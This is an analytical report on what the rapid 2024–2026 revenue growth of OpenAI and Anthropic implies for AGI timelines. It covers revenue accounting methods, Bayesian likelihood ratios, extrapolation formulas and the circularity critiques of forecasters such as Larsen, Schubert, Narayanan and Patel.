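# What fast AI revenue growth does and does not say about AI timelines

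## How fast is AI revenue growing, and what would it mean for that to be evidence about timelines?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. This report uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as human experts. Forecasters disagree about the date by decades. They base their arguments on test scores, the growth of computing power and the history of earlier technologies, and some have recently added AI revenue. The combined revenue of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has grown several-fold a year since 2023.

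Very few companies have grown this fast. Brisk early sales of existing models are consistent with the view that machines will soon be able to do most office work, but also with the view that AI will spread slowly or remain an ordinary if important technology for decades. The growth is therefore evidence about when AGI will arrive only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than the other. Judging that takes elementary probability and some care with the revenue figures, which come in several incompatible kinds.

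### The combined figures

The research group Epoch AI tracks the two companies together. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, give this series for their combined run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year:

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
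| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5-fold in under eight months, a pace of 7.5-fold a year |

That is a fifty-fold rise in a little over two and a half years. You and Bye add the companies together because Anthropic spent much of this time catching up with a larger rival, and a firm can grow very fast by taking a competitor's customers even if the industry isn't growing. Here, both companies clearly grew, and so did the industry. Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's went from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later.

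The inputs are press reports of uneven quality, with uncertain dates, and You and Bye warn against taking the finer calculations literally. An error of a month or a few billion dollars could substantially change the pace for 2026, but it could not change a factor of fifty much.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Recognised revenue is the amount a company booked in a period under accounting rules. The two hardly differ in a mature business, but in a fast-growing one they can differ by a factor of two even when both are reported honestly.

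Suppose a firm takes in $100 million in January and grows by 20% a month. In December it takes in $743 million, so it can truthfully announce a run rate of $8.9 billion. But its revenue for the year is $4.0 billion, because it took in much less in most months than in December. If the same firm grew by 20% a *year*, its December run rate would exceed its annual revenue by about 9%.

Anthropic's 2025 was close to the first case. The company ended the year with a run rate of $9 billion, while its recognised revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that publishes research on private companies. About $2.04 billion of that revenue came in the last quarter. Four times that is $8.2 billion, nearly the run rate, so the gap between the run rate and the year's revenue is almost entirely due to which months are counted.

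Companies also have some freedom in how they annualize recent sales. According to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so sales from an unusually busy four weeks would be multiplied by 13. A run rate is the more current figure but also the more fragile one, and it involves no promise from customers to keep buying.

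The public record of recognised revenue has recently become much better, because Anthropic had to publish accounts before listing its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on November 2, and Nolan (2026) reported the new quarterly results from it in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI remains private, and its quarterly figures reach the public through journalists who have spoken to investors or seen documents. Examples include the reports behind The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* and Dina's (2026) *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

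| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, recognised revenue | OpenAI, reported revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion it booked a year earlier, although quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled over the same year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annual run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. That estimate deserves less weight than the filing, but the two are consistent, because third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion and a growing company's run rate should be higher in its latest month than over its last full quarter.

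None of these figures measures profit. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to Dina, while Anthropic lost $567 million on operations. A sceptic may fairly ask how much demand would remain if customers had to pay the full cost. We can't tell from the losses, because developers' expenses include research on future models as well as the computing that serves current customers. On the other hand, Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, so customers' use of its models grew faster than their spending.

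### Gross and net booking

The two columns of the table are not strictly comparable. Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which rent out computing and take a cut of the sale. If a customer pays $100 for Claude this way, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI books certain partner sales net, meaning it records only its own share. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that both methods follow US accounting rules. The choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

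Differences in how companies count revenue caused confusion in the autumn of 2026. In September many outlets, including Axios, reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $70 billion. In October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. The difference came from accounting, not a change in the business. OpenAI had restated its revenue by Anthropic's method to give investors a like-for-like comparison, and the larger figure was reported without that explanation.

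Cloud sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and it paid partners about 16% of what it earned through them, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Net booking would therefore have lowered its revenue by roughly 8%. If the same proportions held in August 2026, net booking would reduce Anthropic's revenue from $65 billion to $60 billion, the combined total from $105 billion to $100 billion, and combined growth since January from 3.5-fold to 3.4-fold. The adjustment to OpenAI's figure is much larger, $20 billion on a base of $50 billion, which suggests that partners keep a far bigger share of what customers pay for its models. The accounting method therefore matters a great deal when comparing the two companies' revenue, but much less when measuring their combined growth, provided that each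 company uses the same method from year to year.

### Do OpenAI's figures conflict?

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion works out to about $27 billion a year, which appears to conflict with the run rate of more than $40 billion that You and Bye gave for August. Accounting differences don't explain the gap, because both figures follow OpenAI's own method.

The explanation is that the quarter ended on June 30, before OpenAI released a set of new models in July. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's revenue from business customers rose by 32% that month. This can be checked against the third-quarter results, which came out after You and Bye had written. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the quarter and finished September at a run rate of roughly $50 billion, so September must have brought in about $4.2 billion, leaving $5.8 billion for July and August. If revenue grew at a steady rate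 through the quarter, August brought in about $3.3 billion, a run rate of $39 billion.

A separate August report, Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026), puts Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion and more than 50% higher than OpenAI's, which would place OpenAI at about $43 billion or a little under. Everyone rounds these numbers roughly, so $39 billion, "over $40 billion" and $43 billion are consistent. OpenAI did go from a disappointing spring to a very good summer.

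### Short, medium and long timelines

This growth might help distinguish between short, medium and long timelines. A forecaster has short timelines if they expect AGI by about 2030, medium timelines if they expect it between then and about 2040, and long timelines if they expect it later. Most careful forecasters give some probability to all three, and might put 30% on short timelines without considering them the most likely.

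A view about when AGI will arrive is also distinct from a view about how fast AI will spread through the economy once it exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI will transform society gradually, over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their normal-technology view is mainly a claim about diffusion, the spread of a technology through people, firms and working practices after its invention. This view fits well with long timelines, but revenue might be evidence against one without being evidence against the other.

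Sales in 2026 could be evidence about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050 because both the sales and the arrival date depend on the present state of the technology. If AGI is four years off, today's models are probably already close to doing whole jobs and improving quickly, and customers should be finding them very useful. If it is thirty years off, today's models may lack something important. It is much less clear that this would show up in sales, since a tool can fall far short of an expert and still be worth a great deal of money.

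### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The rule for using it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

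Prior odds are a person's odds before the observation, and posterior odds are their odds after it.

Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 30% chance, so the prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If fast revenue growth is twice as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the prior odds by 2 gives posterior odds of 0.86, which is a probability of 46% (0.86 divided by 1.86). With a ratio of 1, the forecaster should stay at 30%, however fast revenue grew. Reaching 90% would take a ratio of 21.

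The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. Someone who began at 5% and accepts the same ratio of 2 ends up just under 10%. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence and still disagree about AGI without either making a mistake.

The formula also shows why a very surprising observation can be weak evidence. If, at the start of 2024, fifty-fold growth by August 2026 had a 20% chance on short timelines and a 10% chance on long ones, the ratio would be 2. If the chances were instead 2% and 1%, the growth would have been ten times as surprising, but the ratio would still be 2. To use the growth as evidence for short timelines, one has to show that people with long timelines had *more* reason to be surprised by it than people with short ones, not just that hardly anyone foresaw it.

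How much revenue growth supports short timelines also depends on the alternative. "AGI is not near" covers both 2035 and 2060, and the growth may be stronger evidence against the later date. Suppose a forecaster starts with 30% on short timelines, 30% on medium and 40% on long, and thinks the growth is twice as likely if timelines are short or medium as if they are long. After the update, short and medium timelines are at 37.5% each and long ones at 25%. Short timelines gain 7.5 points, whereas they would have gained 16 if the growth were twice as likely on short timelines as on both alternatives. An argument that revenue growth is evidence against a very distant AGI may therefore be right but add little support for AGI by 2030.

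A forecaster can also err by counting the same evidence more than once. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for separate observations is valid only if each observation adds something that the earlier ones did not already make likely. OpenAI's run rate in August, its third-quarter results and its run rate at the end of September are three reports of one surge. A forecaster who doubled the odds for each would have multiplied them by eight because of that one surge. Someone who has already moved towards short timelines because models became better at writing software makes the same mistake by moving again because customers are paying for those models.

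Revenue at the two leading developers has grown about fifty-fold since the start of 2024, and disputes over accounting don't change that. Whether this is strong evidence that AGI is near is still unsettled, and depends on whether such growth was much more likely if AGI is near than if it is decades away.

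## Why do some forecasters read revenue growth as a sign of short timelines?

Forecasters who argue from revenue growth to short timelines mostly extrapolate. They take AI companies' current revenue, assume it will keep growing at the recent rate, and calculate when it will reach a level that only AGI could plausibly generate. Hardly anyone defends this as a complete method, but several careful forecasters give it some weight.

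### The appeal of revenue

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) addresses readers who distrust speculation and want to see a clear empirical trend. These readers once had good reason to ignore AGI forecasts. The best-known attempt at a rigorous forecast, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, compared the computing power used to train AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and arrived at a median date of about 2052. That comparison is contestable, and the date moved by decades depending on whether the report compared training to a human lifetime of learning or to all of evolution.

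Tests of what AI can do are more direct evidence than revenue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In May 2026 Schubert estimated that this length was doubling every three months. But METR's tasks are unusually well defined, so the results may not carry over to real jobs, which are messier.

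Sales avoid this problem because customers pay to use AI in their actual, messy work. Schubert therefore regards revenue growth as the available evidence that depends least on contestable assumptions. He also thinks the objection that AI is overhyped is more convincing against share prices than against sales. An investor may be buying shares in the hope of profits in 2035, whereas a firm that pays for a coding tool every month can see whether it helps its programmers. He argues that very long timelines require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that anyone who predicts such a slowdown has the burden of proof.

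Schubert's conclusion is more modest than his essay's title suggests. He expects AI to become a large share of the economy within about a decade, and he allows that technical obstacles or politics could delay it. His forecast would still be right if AGI arrived in 2036. Predicting AGI by 2030 from revenue requires an explicit calculation.

### Extrapolating to a target

If revenue multiplies by the same factor every year, the number of years *t* until it reaches a target is

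t = ln(target / current revenue) / ln(annual multiple)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A company that earns $10 billion and grows tenfold a year will reach $1 trillion, a hundred times as much, in ln(100)/ln(10) = 4.61/2.30 = 2 years.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, made the boldest version of this argument early in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen supposed that the leading AI company would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach the lower figure in one year and the upper figure in three, so AGI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

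Larsen used "AGI" to mean AI so useful that AI research would slow down more if the AIs disappeared than if the human researchers did. That is probably an easier milestone than doing nearly all cognitive work as well as experts. He was fairly confident about the revenue range but much less confident about the trend, which he thought would probably slow.

The AI Futures Project had published a more cautious calculation in December 2025. It took the leading AI companies' combined revenue of $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and estimated when it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold, which would take ln(5,000)/ln(4.1) = 8.52/1.41 = 6.0 years, or until around the end of 2031. The project's forecasters admitted that the exercise was somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off. They still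 gave it some weight because AI could in principle do everything.

The third version comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of August 2026, in which You and Bye observed that if frontier AI revenue triples every year, it will match the present world economy in about six years. Starting from their combined figure of $105 billion, the formula gives ln(952)/ln(3) = 6.2 years, which is late 2032. They call this "not really a reasonable forecast". They argue that either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the whole economy. That is hard to dispute, but someone who expects AGI in 2050 can accept it and predict that growth will slow.

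A forecaster can make this calculation without accepting its result. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) applied the same method to the revenue of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. It estimated that this revenue would take seven to eight years to reach $20 trillion a year, about what the world pays in wages for work that can be done remotely. Erdil's own median for the full automation of remote work was about twenty years.

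### How far the dates move

The table below applies the formula to the combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026. Each entry is the year revenue would reach the target.

| Annual multiple | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 5 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 3 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 2 | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 1.5 | 2032 | 2037 | 2043 |
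| 1.25 | 2036 | 2047 | 2057 |

Errors in the starting figure barely change the dates. Counting Anthropic's cloud sales net would suggest starting from $100 billion, which delays the dates in the threefold row by about two weeks.

The choice of target matters more, especially when growth is slow. Raising the target tenfold adds one year if revenue grows tenfold a year, about two years if it triples, and nearly six if it grows by half. Larsen could use such a wide range of targets because his growth rate is high. His upper limit is open to question. He reasoned that if one company earned $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world economy, the whole AI industry would earn 50% to 100% of the world economy. But You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion for the entire generative AI industry in June 2026, and Anthropic accounted for roughly a third of that. If a company with a third of the market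 earned $10 trillion, the industry would earn about $30 trillion, or about 30% of the world economy. Tripling the target to allow for this would add less than six months at Larsen's growth rate and almost three years if revenue grew by half each year.

The date depends most on the annual growth multiple. Revenue reaches $10 trillion in 2028 if it grows tenfold a year, and in 2047 if it grows 25% a year, about as fast as mature technology giants have grown recently. That range covers the whole disagreement between short and long timelines. So the formula can only turn an opinion about future growth into a date, and people disagree about future growth.

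The current multiple is hard to measure. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026. In a comment on Schubert's essay, Josh You calculated that this was roughly 80-fold a year, which would have taken the company to $800 billion by December, but warned that it would be stupid to project it that far. The actual run rate at the end of October was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had risen by $10 billion in a month, according to TMTPost's Chinese news brief *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), which is equivalent to just under fivefold a year. Recognised revenue grew at an annual rate of 4.6-fold between the second and third quarters.

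Larsen's trend has nevertheless held up well so far. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have taken Anthropic to $68 billion at the end of October, and the company was comfortably ahead of that. At October's pace it would pass $100 billion in December. The lead comes from unusually fast growth in the spring, though, and Anthropic has since grown at about half the assumed rate. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, already expected the tenfold trend to end soon and used five- to sevenfold as its median estimate of current growth. If Anthropic grows fivefold a year from $81 billion, it will reach $10 trillion in late 2029 instead of at the end of 2028, so a forecaster who accepts the rest of the argument would move their forecast back by only about a year.

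Further slowing would cause a much longer delay, and there are reasons to expect it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen's colleague at the AI Futures Project, gave one in a reply to him. Anthropic had grown partly by using more of its computing power to serve customers, and Kokotajlo expected its total computing power only to triple in the following year. Tenfold revenue growth would then require more than three times as much revenue from each unit of computing power. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. That spending suits a company that expects revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and looks small for one about to earn ten trillion, although Anthropic can always sign more contracts. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan,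 2026) notes that the company's filing warns of a possible sharp slowdown, but this is only weak evidence because companies that sell shares to the public routinely issue such warnings.

The result also depends on which company's revenue one extrapolates. OpenAI finished September at a run rate of about $50 billion and has been growing roughly threefold a year, which would take it to $10 trillion in mid-2031. Extrapolating from the fastest-growing of several companies is likely to overestimate its future revenue, because part of what made it the fastest was probably temporary. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stayed on their trends, Anthropic would be earning about seventeen times as much as OpenAI by the end of 2028, a gap that would need its own explanation.

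Companies also don't normally grow by the same multiple every year. You's comment quotes an analysis of data from the investor ICONIQ. The analysis found that at fast-growing software companies, the growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Suppose the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is tripling each year, a growth rate of 200%, and that the rate falls by a third with each doubling, first to 133% and then to 89%. Revenue would reach $1 trillion in mid-2029, less than a year later than if it kept tripling, but it would reach $10 trillion in 2038, eight years later than if it kept tripling. If the growth rate instead halved with each doubling, revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2030 and $10 trillion in the 2060s.

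The two companies have not followed this pattern so far, since their combined growth sped up in both 2025 and 2026, so it would be rash to treat these dates as predictions. But the dates do show that a forecaster could be nearly right about revenue in 2029 and still be wrong by decades about when it reaches $10 trillion.

### Does the trend need an explanation?

Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objected to the whole approach, arguing that a trend predicts nothing unless someone can explain what causes it and why the cause will persist. Bouchard borrows this principle from the physicist David Deutsch, who considers a forecast based on an unexplained trend no better than saying that a wizard did it. Extrapolating from a car's acceleration would suggest that the car will exceed the speed of light, but nobody believes this because everyone knows roughly how cars work. Bouchard argued that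 the revenue figures are compatible with an investment bubble, and with AI that is useful for particular jobs but will not lead to AGI any time soon.

Bouchard also draws a poor comparison with the stock market, where nobody can reliably make money by extending the last three years of a share's price chart. Predictable trends in share prices tend to disappear because traders who can see that a share will rise buy it at once, which raises the price now. This doesn't happen to revenue, and a company whose sales have been growing quickly will usually sell more next quarter too.

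Simple extrapolation has done tolerably well at predicting AI revenue a year or two ahead. Someone who assumed at the start of 2025 that the previous year's 3.1-fold growth would continue would have predicted a combined run rate of about $20 billion at the start of 2026 and $41 billion in August 2026. The actual figures were $30 billion and $105 billion. Both predictions were far too low, but anyone who expected growth to slow, as it usually does, would have been further off.

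Bouchard's argument is stronger over longer periods, and You and Bye's own account of the growth helps show why. They say growth curves are often made up of stacked S-curves, each of which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, when its main product was the language model GPT-3 and ChatGPT had only just appeared. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Another curve seems to have begun in late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and AI agents that write software became good enough for many more customers. If this is right, revenue will keep multiplying for as long as new models keep opening up new markets, but past revenue doesn't show how many such markets are left.

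You and Bye add a second part to the causal explanation, which is that revenue pays for computing power, computing power makes better models, and better models bring in more revenue. But anyone who relies on this explanation is forecasting what the technology will be able to do, and Bouchard complained that the argument ends up back at that question.

The AI Futures Project is on the opposite side of the debate but has reached much the same position. Its forecasters prefer to extrapolate AI's abilities because, they say, revenue trends change all the time and it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI. Their August update does use revenue in one of its three methods, relating it to capability scores instead of calendar time, but gives it less weight than estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

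The burden of proof depends on how far ahead one is looking. A sceptic who thinks growth will stop next year should explain why, since it has continued for three years. But no company or technology sector has ever grown to $10 trillion in revenue, so someone who expects the trend to continue that far is making the more surprising claim. Every other successful company has gone through the "dramatic" slowdown that Schubert thinks sceptics must defend. If revenue grew by 50% a year, an excellent result for a business of this size, it would not reach $10 trillion until 2037.

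### The growing puppy

One critic of Larsen's argument had a different objection, which would apply even if the trend had a good explanation. The critic compared the argument to reasoning about a puppy that has doubled in size over the past few weeks. If the puppy keeps growing at this rate, it will soon be bigger than Clifford, the house-sized dog of the children's books. Only a mutant dog could grow that big, so the puppy must be a mutant.

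Each step follows from the one before, but the conclusion is absurd because the argument assumes that the growth will continue. Only a mutant could keep growing like that, so anyone who makes this assumption has already assumed a mutant. Similarly, if only AGI could bring in $10 trillion a year by the end of 2028, then a person who projects that much revenue has already assumed that AGI will arrive by then, and can't use the projection as evidence that it will.

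If AI revenue cannot reach $10 trillion a year by the end of 2028 without AGI, then that revenue cannot be more likely than AGI by the same date. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance must give the revenue at most 10%. A friend who says the trend makes the revenue 50% likely is therefore also saying that AGI is at least 50% likely. They disagree about the revenue because they disagree about AGI, and the friend has not yet given any grounds for the higher estimate of AGI.

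Larsen replied that AI differs from a puppy because we have abundant evidence that puppies stop growing. He argued that humans do all the work in the economy and AI could in principle do everything humans do, so its revenue has an obvious way to keep growing until it takes in most of the economy. He therefore thought critics should give specific reasons for expecting the trend to break.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that the conclusion is absurd, because AI has no known size at which its growth must stop. But the argument is still circular. Most people with long timelines also believe that AI *could* do all economic work. They doubt that it will happen soon, and the possibility alone is not evidence about when it will happen.

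Companies with revenue in the tens of billions have not gone on to multiply it a hundredfold in a few years, so their record gives no reason to expect AI companies to do so. If we knew from other cases that trends of this kind usually continue for another three years, we would have a reason to expect the revenue that didn't depend on any opinion about AI, and someone who gave AGI a 10% chance would have to raise that estimate. Without such a record, a forecaster has to argue that AI is an exception because it will soon be able to do most kinds of work, which is the conclusion the extrapolation was supposed to support.

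Choosing a lower revenue target avoids the circularity, but reaching that target would not show that AGI has arrived. Anthropic is already nearly earning $100 billion a year, so forecasters can predict that it will get there without assuming AGI. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, neither of them from AGI. Larsen's defenders answered that Walmart captures spending that would otherwise go to other shops, whereas AI companies are selling something new. That distinction is fair, and it makes AI revenue a better guide to technical progress than a supermarket's revenue, but it doesn't make $100 billion a sign of AGI. Larsen set his lower limit at $100 billion because he thought AGI was unlikely before the end of 2026, so the early end of his range came from his prior view about timelines rather than from evidence about revenue.

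The revenue that forecasters can predict with confidence is too low to require AGI, so the argument has to rely on higher forecasts, which already assume AGI. There may be amounts in between that today's models could reach only slowly, and some defenders have therefore narrowed the claim to $10 trillion by 2029. But even that revenue would be evidence only once it had been earned.

### Revenue already earned

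The circularity objection does not apply to past growth. The run rate of $105 billion in August 2026 is an observation that could have turned out otherwise, so a forecaster can ask how likely it was on each view of the future. The person from the earlier example, who gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 10% chance, should not change that estimate after extending the revenue line to $10 trillion, but may reasonably change it after learning that revenue rose 3.5-fold in eight months. If such growth was 1.5 times as likely with AGI that close as without it, the 10% becomes about 14%.

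Some forecasters have cited revenue when shortening their timelines. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved up their median dates for Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster progress on METR's tests and the quality of the newest models, but it also cites sales. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release, and Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth had continued past the point where most businesses slow down.

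That is a legitimate use of revenue, since Anthropic had already earned all of it. But the sales and METR's results partly reflect the same improvement in programming, so forecasters shouldn't count both in full. The sales add confirmation that the improvement was useful outside the tests, which addresses Schubert's doubt about the tests.

In May, You judged that Anthropic's growth strongly suggested, but did not prove, that transformative AI was imminent. He was surer that language models would become a bigger business than smartphones or the internet, whose leading companies together take in about $1 trillion a year. This second claim is still a projection, since the two AI companies were earning about a tenth of that in August, but it is a safer one because it doesn't require AGI. It is harder to say whether "strongly suggestive" is right. That depends on how much revenue one should have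 expected by now if AGI were still decades away.

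## Why would someone who expects slow change also expect fast early revenue?

Some people who expected AGI to take longer also expected AI sales to rise very quickly, and they said so before the sales came in. Going into 2026, *AI in 2026*, a forecast by the large venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, predicted that the expected date of AGI would slip during the year while adoption continued its "relentless rise". Start-ups had boasted in 2025 of going from nothing to $100 million in revenue, and Sequoia expected that figure to become $1 billion. Sequoia has an interest as an investor in predicting sales, but its forecast shows that the two expectations were not first combined afterwards to explain away the growth of 2026.

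Someone can expect both because today's models are already worth a lot of money. You and Bye think that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted the existing ones. If combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stops, they still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry.

People with long or medium timelines disagree about what is slowing AI down. Some blame the slowness of people and institutions, some blame an ability the models lack, and some think automating everything will take a very long time. Each explanation is compatible with fast early revenue, for a somewhat different reason.

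### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk at the World Bank, gives an example of each:

- **Invention** produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
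- **Early adoption** is the period in which people learn to use the products, for instance by building simple apps with AI.
- **Adaptation** is the change in organisations, laws and habits that lets society get the full benefit. The slides suggest software tailored to each individual user.

Each stage has its own speed limit. People's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while reforming an institution can take almost any length of time. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay does.

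In September 2025 the two published a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. It corrects the common misreading that they expect AI research to stall. They expect effects on society to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they think people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be "pretty much like" 2025. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) accepted that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He still defended the framework, barring a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

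The trading firm Citadel Securities has similarly argued that a technology able to speed up its own development does not necessarily speed up its own adoption, in a note quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026).

In this scheme, AI companies earn money as soon as there are products and people willing to try them, but most of the effect on society comes only after people and organisations adapt. A developer can therefore sell to millions of customers before any of them has reorganised. The guide treats the industry's shift from building models to building products as a sign that companies were starting to accept the normal-technology view. OpenAI had begun sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use AI. This work is slow, but customers pay for the result.

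That is an inference from the framework, though. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have published any forecast of AI revenue, and the guide contains none. Anyone who says the growth of 2026 refutes or confirms their view has had to work out for themselves what the view predicts.

They did make a claim about how people use AI. "Deployment is not diffusion," they wrote, meaning that a company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight without many of them using it for much. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of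 working hours.

These figures predate the 2026 sales boom, and revenue is more directly relevant to them than the number of users is. A rapid rise in sales to customers who pay by usage means that some customers are using AI much more intensively. Narayanan and Kapoor asked people to measure intensity, and by that measure 2026 was not an especially slow year.

### Useful models that lack something

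Others think the obstacle is the models themselves. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in June 2025 that the main bottleneck was continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that a whole supply chain of firms had sprung up to build environments where AI companies' models could practice skills such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. If the companies were close to a system that learned as people do, he reasoned, there would be little point in training it in each skill beforehand.

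But a developer can sell each of those skills. A model that handles Excel well is worth paying for in every office that uses Excel, even if it can't teach itself another program. Revenue can keep rising as developers add skills one at a time, without the models getting much closer to learning on the job. Patel therefore expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

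Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He thought that current models generalise far worse than people and that the field needed new ideas as well as bigger computers. He said AI companies could make enormous revenue even if the existing approach stalled, though perhaps not profits, since they would all be selling much the same thing. He guessed that a system able to learn like a human was five to twenty years away.

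Patel and Narayanan give conflicting explanations for why AI had not transformed the economy by 2025. Patel considered talk of slow diffusion an excuse. He argued that if the models resembled human workers, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people, since an AI can read all of a company's documents in minutes and a firm can copy one that works well. Someone who agrees with him should therefore treat a jump in revenue as evidence of what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's view gives less reason to do so, because customers may only be starting to use abilities the models already had.

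The missing-ability view doesn't imply long timelines either. By November 2026, Patel expected recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still maintained that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Someone can believe that models lack an ability and also that AI researchers, with AI's help, will soon find a way to add it. Sales of current models are weak evidence about how long that will take.

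### Automation that grows large, but gradually

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to do everything eventually, but expects this to take a while. In a debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, which is at the far end of medium timelines as defined here.

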